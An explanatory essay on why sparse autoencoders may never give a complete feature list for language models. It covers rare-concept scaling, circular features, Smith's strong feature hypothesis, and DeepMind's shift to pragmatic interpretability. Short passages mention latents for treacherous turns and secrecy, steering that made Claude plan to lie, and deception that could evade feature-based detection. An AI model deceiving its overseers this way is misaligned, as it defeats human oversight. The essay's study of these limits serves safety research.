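In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, though only 12 million were alive in the largest. To check whether an SAE had a latent for a concept, the team gave Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. A language model described these latents, and a person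 judged whether any description singled out the concept.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. But "Scaling Monosemanticity" found latents in its largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs.

They then ran the test on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 names in each group, and counted how often each name appears in text like the SAEs' training data. Common names almost always had a latent and rare ones seldom did. Plotted against frequency on a logarithmic scale, the share of names with a latent rises in an S-shaped curve. Wider SAEs reached rarer names, and the three curves nearly coincided once the team multiplied each frequency by the number of live latents. A name had an even chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below

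$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

For the largest SAE, this is about one token in 12 million. A concept ten times rarer would need about ten times as many live latents, or 120 million. The full dictionary may have to grow faster than the number of live latents, because wider SAEs had more dead latents. From the smallest SAE to the largest, width grew 32-fold but the number of live latents grew only about 11-fold. If that pattern continued, 120 million live latents would take a dictionary of nearly 900 million, about 26 times as wide as the largest SAE. Better training could avoid much of this waste, since only 7% of latents were dead in the GPT-4 SAE of Gao and colleagues.

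The compute needed to train an SAE grows faster than the number of latents. Learning a concept ten times rarer takes about ten times as many latents. It also takes ten times as much training data if, as Templeton and colleagues assume, an SAE has to see a concept a fixed number of times to learn it. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so it rises about 100-fold. To learn a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, an SAE would need about a billion live latents, 85 times as many as the largest SAE had, and roughly 7,000 times the compute.

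The team had no estimate of how many features Sonnet has. They thought it quite likely that the total was orders of magnitude larger than the number they had found, and that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model did.

The curve is a rough guide. It covers only concepts with one-word names, and a text search for a name like "lead" also counts the verb. The SAEs' training text also closely resembled the model's, so nobody can tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAEs' text or in the model's text matters. If the SAEs' text matters, researchers could add text about a rare concept to it, as Anthropic did with biology for its classifier of harmful prompts. But they can only do this for concepts they have already thought of, so it wouldn't help them find the unknown dangers that a complete list might reveal.

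General ideas about deception, such as treacherous turns, biding one's time and secrecy, are common in fiction, and the dictionaries had latents for these three. Amplifying the secrecy latent made Claude plan to lie to the user. An unusual method of deception that appears in only a handful of documents is much less likely to have its own latent.

A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Sonnet might similarly represent some boroughs as combinations of more general features, in which case the autoencoder would not be missing features for those boroughs.

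### Features that are circles

The second obstacle is that some features may need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for such features. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation of its space splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A place's latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so a model could represent them as two separate features. A circle doesn't split this way, because a point's horizontal position almost determines its vertical one.

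To find such features, they grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In one GPT-2 group, the days of the week lay in order around a circle. Other groups showed the same pattern for the months and for the years of the 20th century. The days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger open model.

The researchers then tested whether models compute with these circles, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about weekdays and 125 of 144 about months. The researchers moved the activation for one day to another day's place on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. They also tried points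 inside and outside the circle, where activations would not normally fall, and found that the point's angle determined which day Mistral used.

The circle is therefore a feature in the strict sense, a variable the model uses. GPT-2 has the same circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions, so finding a circle does not prove that a model calculates with it.

Engels and colleagues don't know how common such features are. They examined 1,000 groups of latents in GPT-2, and few of the groups that scored well on their tests were as easy to interpret as the calendar circles. There may be few such features, most may have more than two dimensions, or the method may be too weak to find them.

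### Counting the latents on a circle

An SAE can't represent a circle with one latent. Suppose a feature's values lie on a circle of radius 1. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point exactly, but most points need two of them at once. A sparser code gives each latent its own arc. If n latents point in evenly spaced directions and only the nearest one fires, the average squared error is

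$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\,\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

| Latents on the circle | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 0.006 |

The error keeps falling as the number of latents grows, so there is no correct number of them. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) reports this result for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. The latents spread out around the circle, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens. A single model feature can therefore appear as four dictionary entries or as 24, depending on the SAE's width and sparsity.

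A list of accurate entries can also omit structure that the model uses. Seven latents, one for each day, would reconstruct the weekday circle well and be easy to describe. But a list of seven separate days doesn't include their order, which the model needs to count forward from Monday.

### Do common shapes crowd out rare features?

Covering a circle with many latents matters mainly because it can use up room in the dictionary, and Michaud and colleagues worked out when this happens. They treat training as a choice of how many latents to assign to each feature. If every feature needs just one latent, an SAE with N latents learns the N most common features, and a dictionary ten times as wide learns ten times as many.

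Now suppose that features are curves or surfaces, which the literature calls manifolds, and that extra latents keep reducing the error on each one. Let the frequency of the i-th most common feature be proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and let the loss on a feature with n latents be proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. The number of features with at least one latent then grows as

$$D(N) \propto \begin{cases} N & \text{if } \beta > \alpha \\ N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} & \text{if } \beta < \alpha \end{cases}$$

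In the second case, the SAE lowers its loss more by refining common features than by learning rare ones. A single common feature can be enough to cause this. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

Nobody knows α or β for a real model. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions. A very speculative estimate, based on how quickly language models improve with size, puts α between 0.07 and 0.34. If α is 0.34 and β is 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide would find only about six times as many features.

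The results for rare names in Claude 3 Sonnet can't settle the matter. According to the same formulas, when common features take most of the latents, the frequency of the rarest feature found falls as $N^{-(1+\beta)}$. For a small β, this is close to the observed 1/N. But we would also expect 1/N without this crowding if concepts follow Zipf's law, under which the n-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/n.

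The problem may be mild. When the points varied in their distance from the centre as well as their angle, the SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, or four for a flat circle. Real features probably vary like this too, since the radius of the calendar circles in GPT-2 depends on how strongly the feature is present.

Fixed thresholds may explain why this variation matters. A latent with a threshold of 0.9 fires within 26 degrees of its direction at a strength of 1, within 63 degrees at a strength of 2, and never at a strength of one half, so it can't cover the same narrow arc at every strength. The experiments used ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. A TopK SAE compares latents with each other instead of with a fixed threshold, so it might still divide the circle finely.

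Michaud and colleagues also looked for crowding in the Gemma Scope SAEs. If many latents were crowded onto one small shape, their directions should be almost identical. They found few latents with such close neighbours, and in the SAE they inspected, those neighbours were dead.

### Curved features in Llama

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined how SAEs handle curved features in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's activations for ages, temperatures, colours, years and days of the week lay along smooth curves or surfaces. Gradually moving an activation from its typical value for Wednesday to its typical value for Thursday also changed the model's output probabilities smoothly, so the model seems to use the points in between.

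An ideal SAE would assign each curve a small, fixed group of latents, about as many as the dimensions the curve occupies. None of the five types of SAE tested did this. They needed many more latents, which partly duplicated each other. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some latents that fire on years ending in a particular digit and others that carry information about the decade. A list of these latents would include parts of dates but not the timeline they belong to.

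The team then tried to recover the curves by grouping latents that tend to fire together, or that avoid each other, after allowing for how often each one fires. This recovered the known features for temperature and colour, as well as one the team had not been looking for, which tracks uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping latents by the similarity of their decoder directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed to separate the known features in this test. Bhalla and colleagues regard their own grouping as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

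Some researchers argue that curved features explain many of the negative results about SAEs. Two training runs may divide the same curve at different points, so their latents disagree even though both describe the curve correctly. Steering with one latent may push an activation off the curve instead of along it. Curvature plausibly explains some of the failures but not all of them, because SAEs also miss features in *SynthSAEBench*, where every feature is a straight direction.

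A complete list of features could still exist if some features are curved, because its entries could be shapes instead of directions. Engels and colleagues propose a version of superposition in which each activation is a sum of a few low-dimensional features. But the number of latents would then not equal the number of features, and researchers would need a reliable way to assemble features from latents.

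### The strong feature hypothesis

A more basic doubt is whether everything a model computes with could appear on such a list at all. Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, raised it in a 2024 essay called *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis:

- **Weak:** networks represent some or many of their features as directions.
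- **Strong:** networks represent all, or the vast majority, of their features as directions.

Smith considers the weak version well supported. The strong version is much more speculative, and finding more directions that work does little to support it.

The weak version is enough for finding one worrying feature. The enumeration argument depends on the strong version, because its premise is that no dangerous feature is on the list and its conclusion is that the model has none. If some of the model's computation doesn't use directions, that conclusion could be false even if the list included every direction.

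The argument also requires each direction to have a single meaning that people can understand on its own. Smith gives the example of a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step. The variable has a simple role in the computation, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the input or output. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate it would have trouble working out what it does.

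The essay draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that a system can have knowledge without storing it as an explicit statement. For example, AlphaZero, a chess program, might prefer move A to move B because a long search through possible continuations turned out better for A. The program must store its decision somewhere, but it may have no variable that holds the reason. Similarly, a bacterium behaves as if it were trying to reproduce as much as possible, although nothing inside it represents that goal. If an AI system could pursue a goal or deceive people in this way, a search for a "deception" feature would find nothing.

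This also changes how to interpret the London boroughs result. Smith points out that when a model can output a fact but the autoencoder has no latent for it, researchers often infer that a feature is missing. That inference is valid only if a model must have a direction for every fact it can output.

Smith's examples show that tacit knowledge is possible, but they don't show that language models rely on it for anything dangerous. He acknowledges the objection that language models don't include an explicit tree search. The part of the reconstruction error that stays constant as SAEs get wider fits his view, but mistakes by the SAEs could also cause it.

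In the comments on the same essay, Smith noted that stronger versions of the hypothesis seem to predict that a good enough SAE would settle on one set of features, and that he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. In their atomic theory, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg have since described conditions under which SAEs would recover such a set. But in a later review of his essay, Smith was more confident and thought he should have called the hypothesis wrong. He also wrote that far fewer researchers now believe it, and that SAEs are more useful for exploration than for finding a model's true variables.

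### DeepMind's change of priorities

In a March 2025 post, Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give basic SAE research a lower priority. They thought SAEs were clearly far from capturing a model's true concepts, and were unsure whether such concepts exist. But they thought an approximate picture might still be enough to debug a strange failure or to notice that a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

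But the team reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with such ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible, and it ran the experiment on harmful prompts to test this. The result was disappointing, as were other groups' results on steering and unlearning. The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and that the field had probably invested too much in them.

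The team still kept SAEs as a tool, and said it could return to researching them if it saw a promising direction or progress on the core problems. It recommended studying particular faults, as the work on Matryoshka SAEs had done for absorption, instead of competing for slightly better reconstruction at a given sparsity. It also suggested looking for ways to train SAEs with less compute, since researchers who no longer expect a canonical list can accept a lower-quality dictionary. Its own plans included comparing related models and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. DeepMind also continued to release dictionaries, including Gemma Scope 2, a collection for its Gemma 3 models, in December 2025.

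In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said his team had spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve mediocre measures of SAE quality, and he didn't think he had learned much from it. In another project he described, the method that worked was subtracting a model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another.

The team's approach, pragmatic interpretability, measures progress on tasks that stand in for real safety problems. A critical essay, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, describes the older approach as a slow bet that understanding networks will prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance. The essay accepts that this is hard to defend when time seems short, but objects to keeping the tools of interpretability while judging them by a chosen metric. A good score may not reflect any understanding of the model, as the experiment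 with professors and nurses showed when simply deleting gendered words succeeded.

### Marks on approximate understanding

Sam Marks never expected a complete list of features. He treated SAEs as an elaborate form of clustering with a loose connection to the model's mechanisms. He thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful. He agrees that people who saw SAEs as a step towards listing every feature have good reason to be disappointed.

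In *downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks explains how he would judge the field instead. He worries that an apparent insight may be an illusion, like saliency maps that look convincing on untrained networks, or true but unimportant. He illustrates the second worry by comparing interpretability with neuroscience. Some neuroscientists have long hoped to develop a truth serum, but as far as he knows, no serum based on their research works better than alcohol.

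His remedy is to use interpretability on a task whose goal doesn't mention interpretability, and to beat every other method that follows the same rules. The task can be artificial. In the experiment with professors and nurses, the rules forbid collecting new data that separates gender from profession. If such data were allowed, his own method would almost certainly lose.

The post *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* argues that standard machine learning is better for problems that are easy to detect in a model's behaviour. That leaves interpretability with the problems that are harder to see from outside. A method that finds some of these would make a model safer, but the model may still have a problem when the method finds nothing.

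### Pursuing a fuller decomposition

Other researchers still want to break models down into their parts, though not necessarily with today's SAEs. Tom McGrath of Goodfire, an interpretability company, was puzzled by DeepMind's decision. He said his field was attached to the goal rather than the details of the method, and that learning without labels was the only way to discover something truly new. Bhalla and colleagues, including McGrath, want new methods that look for shapes from the start instead of assembling them from latents afterwards.

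Templeton and colleagues suggested two ways to make larger dictionaries practical to train. One is to split an SAE into many parts and run only a few of them on each token. The other is to learn rare features from less data, perhaps by using information about how activations affect the model's output. Neither makes a circular feature easier to represent, so even a very large dictionary would need some way to group its latents.

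Transcoders imitate the model's computation instead of copying its activations, which addresses the worry that SAEs describe the data more than the model. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders also handle features spread over several layers, which Templeton and colleagues considered a fundamental problem for SAEs. Arthur Conmy of the DeepMind team called this work exciting but saw many uncertainties to resolve before it would directly help safety. Parameter decomposition goes further and tries to split the model's weights into simple components that each matter on only a few inputs.

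A complete list would still not explain how the features interact. Researchers at Anthropic write in the Transformer Circuits Thread, their online journal, that when two layers hold their features in superposition, the weights connecting those features are also in superposition. Many of the connections a researcher calculates would then be side effects of overlapping directions, even with the correct features. Two layers with 10 million features each have 100 trillion possible connections. To show that a deception feature plays no part in a decision, a researcher would have to separate the connections that matter from those that only reflect this overlap.
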